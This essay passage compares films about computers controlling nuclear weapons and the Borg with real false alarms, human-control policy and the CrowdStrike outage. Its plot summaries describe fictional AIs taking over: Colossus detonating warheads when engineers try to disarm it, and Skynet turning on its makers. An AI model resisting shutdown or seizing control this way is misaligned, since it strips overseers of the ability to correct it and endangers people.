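### Whether films cause the fear

HAL, Colossus and Skynet did not exist in 1963, so the best-known films cannot have created the unease that Lee measured that year. Portrayals such as *R.U.R.* and *Metropolis* already existed, as did alarming journalism. According to Ensmenger (2010), *Collier's* asked in this period whether a mechanical brain could replace its readers, and *Fortune* wrote that office workers, at least, were in danger.

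IBM evidently believed that a film could help, and it helped make *Desk Set*, a 1957 comedy in which an office gets a computer and the fear that it will replace people turns out to be naive. Ensmenger describes the film as part of a longer campaign to convince the public that computers were not about to take over the world's affairs. He calls it a triumph for IBM, but he means as public relations, not as a measured change in what audiences believed. Six years later, Lee still found the idea of the thinking machine in people's answers, though it might have been more common without the film.

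*WarGames*, a film about a boy who breaks into a military computer, opened in June 1983. By September, 88% of Americans told Harris that computerised records were vulnerable to tampering. Taken alone, that figure could overstate the film's effect, because the survey reported in 1980 had already found 80% saying that computers made it easier to get at confidential information. The questions differ, so the film may have added something, but most of the worry was probably there before it opened.

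Survey questions can also prompt people to think of the fiction. Less than four months before 1984 began, Harris asked how close America was to the world of Orwell's novel. He found that 69% thought it at least somewhat close, but it is hard to tell how many would have made the comparison on their own.

A survey might find that people who watch many films about hostile AI fear AI more than people who watch none. The films might have frightened them, or people who already worried about AI might have chosen the films. A third factor, such as age or personality, might also influence both the fear and the viewing. Sindermann and others (2022), in a study that Brauner and colleagues cite, linked fear of AI to neuroticism in both China and Germany. If anxious people also watched more thrillers than other people, or fewer, fear of AI could correlate with film viewing even if no film had changed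 anyone's opinion.

Researchers can adjust statistically for other factors they have measured. In the Texas survey, older people were more doubtful that ordinary people could afford the new technology, with a correlation of −0.14 between age and optimism. But the older respondents also had less education and lower incomes. When Reese and colleagues held both constant, the correlation shrank to −0.08, so education and income accounted for nearly half of the apparent effect of age. Researchers can only adjust for things they thought to ask about, and the adjustment can't show whether the fear or the viewing came first.

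Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Kelley and others (2021) surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries and found that people were more worried in the United States, Canada and Australia, and more excited in India, Brazil and Nigeria. Hollywood might partly explain the difference, but so might incomes, jobs and local news. In China, Cui and Wu (2019) found that people who used media more tended to view AI more favourably. Brauner and colleagues suggest this may reflect state control of the media.

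An experiment avoids most of these problems. Researchers would assign people at random to watch *The Terminator* or a film without computers, and ask both groups about AI before, straight afterwards and some weeks later. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured. Researchers usually measure the effect by dividing the difference between the groups' average answers by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on a six-point scale and the *Terminator* group ends up 0.3 points more fearful, the effect is 0.2, which most psychologists would call small. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect *d* reliably takes about 16/*d*² people in each group, so this experiment would need about 400 in each.

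The later questions matter a lot, because a fear that fades within a week would hardly affect people's votes or the laws they support. Even a large, careful experiment would measure only the effect of one more film, because most adults in the comparison group would also have grown up with films about killer robots. Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up without such films.

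## Computers in charge of nuclear weapons: three films and the record of false alarms

Three films released between 1970 and 1984 gave a fairly detailed account of how a computer might start a nuclear war, or rule by threatening one. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported missile attacks that were not happening. Enough records of those false alarms survive to compare them with the films step by step.

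### How the machines get the missiles

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American president gives a computer, Colossus, control of the country's nuclear weapons because Colossus feels no fear or anger. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply and defences, so that nobody can alter it or switch it off. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two computers develop a language that their makers can't follow. When the governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and the governments quickly restore the link. Engineers then try to disarm the missiles secretly during routine servicing. Colossus notices, detonates two warheads in their silos, and announces that it will now run the world.

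*WarGames* begins with a drill in which some officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Officials conclude that people can't be relied on to launch and replace them with a computer at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air-defence command. A teenager looking for unreleased games dials in by telephone and starts one called "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer cannot tell the game from a war, so it puts simulated Soviet attacks on NORAD's screens and keeps playing after he hangs up. The officers decide to wait and see whether anything explodes, and nothing does. The computer then starts working out the launch codes. Unplugging it won't help, because the computers in the silos would treat its shutdown as a sign that NORAD had been destroyed and launch their missiles. It stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games have no winner.

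A few lines of dialogue in *The Terminator* describe a defence network that people trusted to run everything. It comes to see all humans as a threat, including those on its own side. The sequel explains that the network, Skynet, attacks them by firing American missiles at Russia because it knows the Russians will fire back.

All three disasters start when people decide to give a machine authority that nobody can take back. They have sensible reasons for doing this. They worry that a person will panic, refuse an order or react too slowly.

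### How the United States checked a warning

In 1980, four American command posts watched for a Soviet attack: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; and the Pentagon's main and reserve command centres. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained how the posts worked together in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors and radars tracked the missiles themselves, so a real attack should have shown up in two physically different ways. All four posts received some of this data directly, but much of it went only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results.

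Officers discussed doubtful signals in conference calls at three levels:

- A missile display conference brought together the duty officers. They held 3,703 routine ones in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and could send airborne command posts into the sky. There were four in those eighteen months.
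- A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Nobody had ever called one.

Dismissing false signals was therefore daily work, but could still be frightening. One of the four threat assessment conferences was held in October 1979, when a piece of a rocket falling from orbit appeared on radar as a missile off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said it made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

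### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, shows that NORAD was testing software on its 427M computers when the simulation somehow crossed into the regular display. Newspapers had reported, incorrectly, that somebody loaded the wrong tape. Investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but did not get the money.

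The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what happened next in a secret memo to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded with a covering note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed evidence that did not fit a real attack. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, detected none. Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

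Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert, and Kimball (2019) writes that both forces were on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. His account is probably more accurate because, although he had an interest in reassuring the president, he was writing in secret to a man who could easily have checked.

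The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the Soviets had reason to worry. He said that such alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

### June 1980: a chip that wrote the number 2

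NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty chip, which cost about 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see the errors because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, pieces together the early hours of 3 June from several official accounts that do not fully agree. In Washington time, the sequence was roughly this:

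- 02:25: SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it shows 200.
- 02:27: SAC orders its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.
- 02:28: NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. SAC's display clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board.
- 02:31: SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- 02:37: The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles.
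- 02:39: The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference. A minute later, NORAD judges the information false.
- 02:49: The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference.
- 02:51: The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- 02:54: NORAD formally states that there is no attack.
- 02:58: SAC ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

Hart and Goldwater interviewed Air Force staff and found that every command post had recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called the higher-level conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, since calling that conference led to a command plane taking off.

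Three days later, NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and the error came back. SAC crews again started their engines. NORAD formally ruled out an attack within about four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, 17 in all. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, seems to be wrong in listing a threat assessment conference that day. Hart and Goldwater don't include one, and Odom's White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the officers contained the alarm below that level.

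The chip is a good but incomplete explanation. Putting twos among zeros can produce 2, 200, 220, 2,000 or 2,020, but not the 9,000 missiles that appeared for a few seconds at the reserve command centre on 28 May, or the six on the Pentagon's display on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

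GAO put more weight on design and procedure. It traced the 1979 and 1980 failures to faulty operating procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. It also acquired a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would have to test software on the live system again.

The best-known story from these years concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979,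 while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm came at the right hour and the missile counts in the story are close to those on the displays. A later National Security Archive release also quotes Odom as saying he monitored the June conference call. If June is right, and Odom learned of the alarm through the conference, NORAD had already judged the data false while Brzezinski still believed the attack was real.

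### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow where staff validated such warnings. Three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and relations with the West were very tense.

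The likely cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. The Soviets had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out of the satellite's sensors, but near the equinox high clouds could reflect sunlight at that angle and look as bright as rocket exhaust. Software that should have filtered out such reflections failed, according to RFE/RL. Petrov recalled in the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* that further automatic checks all confirmed the attack as genuine.

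Petrov decided that the alarm was false, mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that Petrov then had to wait about 23 minutes, until the missiles should have landed, before he could relax. Sweeney also writes that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors, but they probably already knew. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, whose officers were phoning Petrov for information, and that he insisted to them that the alarm was false. There is no sign that any Soviet missile force prepared to fire.

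The evidence does not show that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war, as is popularly claimed. Several more levels of command stood between his bunker and a launch, and Soviet plans at the time relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not on firing at the first warning. Still, Petrov did not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the alarm, and it remains unknown what they would have done.

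### What the films got right

No computer had launched a nuclear weapon or used one to rule a country by the date of the nuclear war in the second *Terminator* film, and none has since.

The recorded false alarms were malfunctions in which computers gave wrong information to people who could check it by telephone. The computers had no goals of their own, did not resist anyone, and had no authority to fire, so the alarms were nothing like the takeovers in *Colossus* and *The Terminator*.

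*WarGames* did better, because its simulated missiles on NORAD's screens closely match what happened in November 1979. But the incident came first, and according to the Air Force Historical Foundation it inspired the film, so the screenwriters deserve credit for choosing a real weakness but not for predicting it. They invented the break-in, the computer that keeps playing, and the removal of the officers' keys.

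The nearest real counterpart to Colossus was Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s because it feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile silos. According to Blair (1993), who interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, the General Staff would activate it by sending a "fail deadly" message containing part of the unlock codes, after which a radio station could work on its own. The National Security Archive notes that Blair was uneasy about so much automation controlled by so few people. Like the system in *Colossus*, Perimeter was designed so that killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. It differed in that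 the General Staff had to switch it on and the reported design kept people in the bunker. Without Russian records, it is hard to know how far this is still true.

The documented false alarms killed nobody, but they led to some flights, used some fuel and caused a few terrifying minutes. NORAD made its repairs in direct response to the faults, not the films, and had begun them before *WarGames* opened, although the film later affected President Reagan. *Colossus* came out early enough to have influenced the people who designed these systems, but nothing in the declassified records suggests that it did.

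### Judgement or luck

Officials at the time thought the alarms showed that human judgement worked. Brown told Carter that the events of November 1979 were reassuring on the whole, because the system let people override the computer's mistakes. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country depended on computers but "we are not controlled by them". They denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war in June 1980, and defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines as a prudent step that did not commit anyone to an attack.

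GAO was more concerned, writing that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 it reported that false events at NORAD had not stopped. After the alarms of May and June 1980, Brown himself told Carter that he considered the situation very serious.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have had worse consequences during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also argues that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking whether they had designed the system badly. Blair adds that American war plans from the late 1970s included an option to fire before an incoming attack landed, which weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

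SAC's behaviour on 6 June supports the sceptics. By then everyone knew that the system was producing false numbers, but the duty officers still sent the crews to their bombers. They were following instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little if that person is following a checklist that leaves no room for distrusting the display. SAC later changed the instructions to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

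Petrov also thought luck played a part. He believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported the attack as real, and said of his superiors that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". His reasoning would not have helped in Colorado in 1979, when the simulated attack was large and realistic because somebody had designed it that way. Officers there recognized the error because satellites and radars showed no attack. In 1983 the satellite itself was at fault, and the small number of missiles it reported made Petrov suspect a false alarm. Something different exposed the error each time, which is encouraging if the safeguards are seen as layers. But neither case shows what would have happened if the sensors themselves had reported a large false attack.

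Four good outcomes are also too few to show how reliable people are. If officers had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each alarm as real, they would judge all four correctly about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). If the chance were 10%, they would do so about 66% of the time. The record fits both error rates fairly well, and the history of near misses is also a biased sample. Neither rate is an estimate of the chance of war, because accepting an alarm is not the same as launching a missile.

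Judgement probably worked because the officers had independent sensors, a telephone, and a few minutes to check the alarms. It was also luck that the alarms came on days when nobody in power was expecting an attack.

### The rules on human control

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and people have to carry out the order. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year. A posture review is only a statement of policy, and the next president can replace it.

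Congress went a little further in December 2024, when the annual defence act made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy carries no penalties. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

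Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so jointly with the United States. The statement included no means of verification, and Russia, which inherited Perimeter, was not a party to it.

These commitments rule out the situation in *Colossus*, at least on paper. They do much less to prevent the one in *WarGames*, where the trouble starts with what people see on their screens, because none of them bans AI from the computers that analyse warnings. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, said that AI should not be "in the loop" when anyone decides on using a nuclear weapon. Podvig replies that people already make such decisions with information that computers have processed. The officers of June 1980 distrusted their displays partly because the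 numbers made no sense. He asks what they would have done if an AI system had given them a polished assessment, and they had rung NORAD and found that nobody there knew how it had reached its conclusion either.

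## The Borg and the fear of being absorbed by a network

The Borg, the best-known enemies in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, make people part of the machine, whereas Colossus and Skynet threaten them from outside. The Borg are living beings with machine parts, and a constant link joins them in a single mind called the Collective. Anyone they capture receives implants and becomes a "drone" with no will of their own. The Borg call this assimilation, and warn their victims that "resistance is futile".

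The series follows the crew of the starship *Enterprise* under Captain Jean-Luc Picard. Four stories did most to shape the Borg:

- "Q Who" (1989): a nearly all-powerful being called Q throws the *Enterprise* into distant space to show Picard that he is not ready for what is out there. The crew meets a cube-shaped Borg ship and escapes only because Picard begs Q for help. At this stage the Borg want technology more than people.
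- "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990): the Borg assimilate Picard and use what he knows about tactics to destroy a whole fleet with one ship. His crew recaptures him and sends the Borg ship a command to sleep through his link, and the ship destroys itself.
- "I, Borg" (1992): the crew rescues a young drone cut off from the Collective and plans to send him back with a computer virus that would spread to all the others. He starts to think for himself, and Picard drops the plan.
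- *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996): in this film the Borg travel back in time to conquer an earlier Earth. They now have a Queen, who speaks for the Collective.

### What the writers wanted and what critics saw

Maurice Hurley, who created the Borg, needed an enemy because the Klingons of the earlier series had become allies and audiences found their intended replacements, the Ferengi, too comical to be frightening. He first imagined a race of insects, but that would have cost too much for weekly television. The budget was therefore one reason the Borg have machine parts, along with any view about computers.

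The Queen was also a practical choice. Brannon Braga and Ronald D. Moore, who wrote *First Contact*, explained that they had drafted the film with only drones and found that the heroes needed someone to talk to. But she changes what the story is about, because the Borg, who had no leader in 1989, had something close to a dictator by 1996.

Critics have compared the Borg to communism, Japan and collectivism, and Thomas Georges treats them as big business in his book *Digital Soul*. Since the Borg fit a communist state and a large company equally well, they aren't a prediction about either. The political scientists Patrick Jackson and Daniel Nexon suggest that the Borg show how hard it is to represent a collective at all in American culture, and the arrival of the Queen fits that view rather well. The Borg also fit worries about privacy, since drones can hear all of each other's thoughts.

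We can test some of the fears in the Borg story. People might lose their will to a network, they might have no choice about joining it, and everyone in it might share a single weakness.

### Losing your will to a network

Many people now spend most of their waking hours within reach of a phone, and companies' ranking software chooses much of what they see on it. This gives the companies influence, but users still disagree with each other, while a Borg drone can't disagree with the Collective. The Borg's constant supervision is closer to real life than their control of the will. A phone can reveal where its owner went and what they searched for, though it can't extract a memory, as the Borg did with Picard.

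Brain implants look like a closer match to the Borg, but Neuralink's first human implant lets its user do more by himself, whereas a Borg drone loses the ability to act independently. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put the implant into Noland Arbaugh in January 2024. A diving accident had paralysed him from the shoulders down. Electrodes pick up the activity of brain cells when he intends to move, and software turns it into cursor movements on a screen.

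Other implants send signals into the brain. For decades, surgeons have implanted stimulators to reduce tremor in people with Parkinson's disease, and a few of those patients become impulsive or unusually elated as a side effect. So a device can change what a person wants. But doctors adjust the current for one patient at a time, and no implant in medical use merges people's thoughts as the Borg do, though we can't rule out that better implants could.

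### Joining whether you want to or not

People mostly join real networks because they find them useful. They also feel pressure to join and stay, because a platform is more valuable to them when their friends are on it, and leaving means losing touch with some of those friends. In experiments, some users would pay to have everyone, themselves included, leave a platform, which suggests that people sometimes stay mainly because others do.

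Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar, applies the worry to social media in Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure*. He points out that Meta controls three major platforms and has experimented with showing users less news and politics, which he thinks partly explains why its rival X has so much influence. One company's choices can therefore affect public debate among people who never agreed to them. Unlike Borg drones, though, Meta's users can close their accounts or use several platforms at once.

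People have less choice about software that institutions buy. Three companies held half the market for protecting PCs, laptops and other devices in 2023, with Microsoft and CrowdStrike by far the largest, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *It's Not Just CrowdStrike*. Patients depend on their hospital's security software, but they don't choose it and probably never learn its name. The hospital, however, chose it for a good reason and can replace it.

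### One mind, one weakness

The link between the Borg is their great strength. Once a weapon has hit one drone, the others soon adapt to it. But the link can spread a fault or an infection as quickly as a defence. Their enemies exploit this with the sleep command of 1990 and the virus they planned in 1992. In the last episode of *Star Trek: Voyager* (2001), a later series, an infection that spreads through the Collective kills the Queen.

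Computer security has its own version of this problem, called a monoculture after the farming term, in which many computers run the same software, so that one flaw or attack hits them all. The best-known statement of the danger is *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a report that Dan Geer, Charles Pfleeger, Bruce Schneier and other security specialists published in September 2003. They argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk, and they wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy and Microsoft to publish some of its specifications. The digital-rights group EDRi quotes their conclusion that people should avoid a monoculture in operating systems for the same reasons as in farming.

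Using a variety of programs makes a total failure less likely but a partial failure more likely. Suppose any security program has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops every computer running it. If all the hospitals in a city use one program, there is a 1% chance that they all stop together. If half of them use a second program, and the faults are independent, the chance that both programs fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But the chance that at least one fails, stopping at least half the hospitals, rises to about 2%.

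The average number of stopped hospitals is the same in both cases. Variety makes failures more frequent but smaller, which is better if the hospitals that still work can take the others' patients. It's worse for a single hospital that needs both programs, because a fault in either would stop it. If the programs share a component, their faults aren't independent and the city is less safe than it looks.

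The report caused a dispute partly because of who wrote and published it. Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a consulting firm whose clients included Microsoft, and he lost his job over the report. @stake said that he had not got its approval and that the report contradicted the company's views. The publisher was the CCIA, a trade association that was campaigning against Microsoft. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a security risk but found the report and the coverage of it "strangely unsatisfactory". The CCIA's motives may have influenced the choice of remedy, but they don't affect whether one flaw can hit many machines.

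In 2006 Microsoft announced that its next operating system, Windows Vista, would defend against attacks by varying where a program's parts sit in a computer's memory. An attacker who had worked out the layout on one machine then couldn't count on it elsewhere. Geer took this as "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The defence does vindicate his diagnosis, but it also suggests that a dominant company can add some variety to its own product, so breaking its dominance is not the only solution.

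### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. Falcon receives new detection rules several times a day, much as a defence that works for one Borg drone soon reaches the others. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out rules meant to catch a newly observed method of attack, and Windows computers began to crash. CrowdStrike corrected the rules 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024).

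CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between two numbers:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule, which it defined as having 21 inputs. The code on customers' computers supplied only 20.
2. Tests and early rules allowed any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to look at it and nothing went wrong.
3. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value there. A checking program passed the rule because it also assumed that there were 21 inputs.
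4. Falcon tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of the list into memory it should not have touched, and crashed. It had no check to stop it from doing so.

Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so when it crashed, Windows crashed too. It also starts early when a computer boots, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike had sent the rules to everyone at once without first testing them on a small group.

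Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The effects were broad because the organisations that use CrowdStrike run many critical services. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) lists airlines, hospitals, banks, emergency phone lines, factories, courthouses and television stations among those hit. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, and staff switched to paper.

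The number of hospitals affected is in dispute. Researchers who scanned the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals found disruptions at 759, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed to respond, 239 were for patients or their care, such as medical imaging and appointment systems. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike called this "junk science" because the researchers had not confirmed with the hospitals that they used its software or had lost the services. The objection is fair as far as the exact figure goes, and the researchers admitted that a service can fail to respond for other reasons. But CrowdStrike did not offer its own count, although it knows who its customers are.

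There is no established death toll. According to an article from the computing association USENIX, it is likely that some people died or suffered lasting harm because hospitals and emergency services lost capacity, but this is a judgement rather than a count.

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against this kind of outage. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) came out only five days after the outage and covers the 500 largest American companies by revenue, except Microsoft. It estimates losses of $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in banking and about $860 million at six airlines. The press release gives an average of $44 million per Fortune 500 company, but that is the average for only the 125 or so that the outage affected. The average across all of them is about $11 million.

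Fortune (2024) reports two other estimates, from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk analysts CyberCube, but these cover only what insurers would pay. *The Monoculture Tax* (2026), a blog post, gives figures from Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of the Fortune 500, without Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
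| Parametrix | The insured part of those losses | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| Guy Carpenter, in Fortune | Insured losses | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube, in Fortune | Insured losses | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Delta, in *The Monoculture Tax* | Delta's own loss | At least $500 million |

Delta's figure alone is well over half of what Parametrix estimated for all six airlines. Delta may have recovered unusually slowly, or Parametrix's estimate may have been too low. Delta also sued CrowdStrike, which gave it a reason to count every cost it could. None of these figures is a global total, and Parametrix's leaves out the losses of companies that depended on the ones that failed.

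### How well monoculture explains the outage

Geer wrote that there was "nothing new to be said" about the outage. He was right about the mechanism, because one flaw stopped millions of computers that shared it. But his report had blamed the dominance of Windows, and more than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected. The dangerous monoculture was a much smaller group of large organisations that ran the same security program on Windows, and counting how many of the world's computers run a program would not have revealed it.

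There is fairly good evidence that variety limited the damage. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, so they kept working. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that 700 of the roughly 6,000 technology companies it monitors reported interruptions that day, compared with about 300 on a normal workday. Some earlier outages had affected more than 1,000. Parametrix attributes the limited damage among these companies to their heavy use of Linux. The limited damage matters because so many other businesses rely on them.

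Raghavan and Schneier blame the market, in which companies give up resilience for expediency. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* quotes a related point Schneier made in 2020, that systems built for efficiency break under stress and we need to put some inefficiency back. The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because a hospital that keeps two security programs has to pay for both, train people on both and repair the flaws in both.

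CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first, and to larger groups only if nothing breaks. If the first group had been 1% of the affected machines, the faulty update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The drawback is that the computers updated last wait longer for protection against a new attack.

The comparison with the Borg has clear limits. Computers stopped working in the outage because of a malfunction, and nobody gained control of them. No central mind directed the hospitals and airlines. They had each bought Falcon for protection and could stop using it. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

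CrowdStrike could, however, change what ran on millions of other people's computers within minutes. It did so by mistake in July 2024, and an attacker with the same kind of access could do it on purpose, as the people behind NotPetya did in 2017 when they spread destructive software through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program.

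## Warnings that changed the outcome: WarGames in Washington and the year 2000 bug

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, his official retreat, on the weekend it opened in June 1983. Fifteen months later he signed the first White House directive on hacking. This is probably the best-documented case of a film about a dangerous computer affecting government policy.

The warning about the year 2000 bug came from programmers, and organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars acting on it. Very little went wrong when the date came, and people still disagree about whether the spending prevented a disaster.

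### Reagan's question

Most versions of the *WarGames* story go back to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes the central passage. A few days after seeing the film, Reagan summarised its plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan (2016) writes that the question led to a series of memos and studies, which ended when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984.

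Some later accounts exaggerate the film's role. According to *AMMC #2*, a film newsletter, Reagan was so frightened by the film that he held the meeting to discuss it, and the meeting led directly to the main American law against hacking. Pressman (2020), in *Game over for the 'Wargames' hacking law?*, also traces the law to Reagan's fear after seeing the film. But in Kaplan's book, the meeting was about a new missile and arms talks, and Reagan brought up the film himself. The law was also separate from Reagan's directive, which told the government how to protect information. Congress wrote the law and had started on it before the film came out.

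A CIA file gives some independent evidence on the timing. It contains a draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), and a covering note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had gathered a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film. Its draft extended the directive to computers, which the note's author thought changed its scope significantly.

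These dates fit Kaplan's account. They also show that officials were revising an existing policy, which they might have done without the film. The note doesn't mention *WarGames*, but that is weak evidence against the film's influence, because its writer was warning a colleague about a quarrel between agencies and had no reason to mention a film the president had watched. The film probably hastened the revision, and it may be the reason the revision included computers. The government would probably have added them before long anyway. In October 1983 GAO, Congress's auditor, was already telling a House subcommittee in *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983) that agencies needed a comprehensive policy.

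### What the directive ordered

In the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the full title of NSDD-145, Reagan set different rules for three kinds of information:

- Agencies had to secure systems with classified information by whatever means were necessary.
- They had to protect other government information in proportion to the threat, if losing it could harm national security.
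- They were to encourage and advise private companies that held sensitive information, and to help them where appropriate.

Reagan made the secretary of defence responsible for carrying this out. Under him, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, became "national manager" for the security of telecommunications and computers. The director could examine government systems for weaknesses, approve security standards and equipment, and review what agencies planned to spend.

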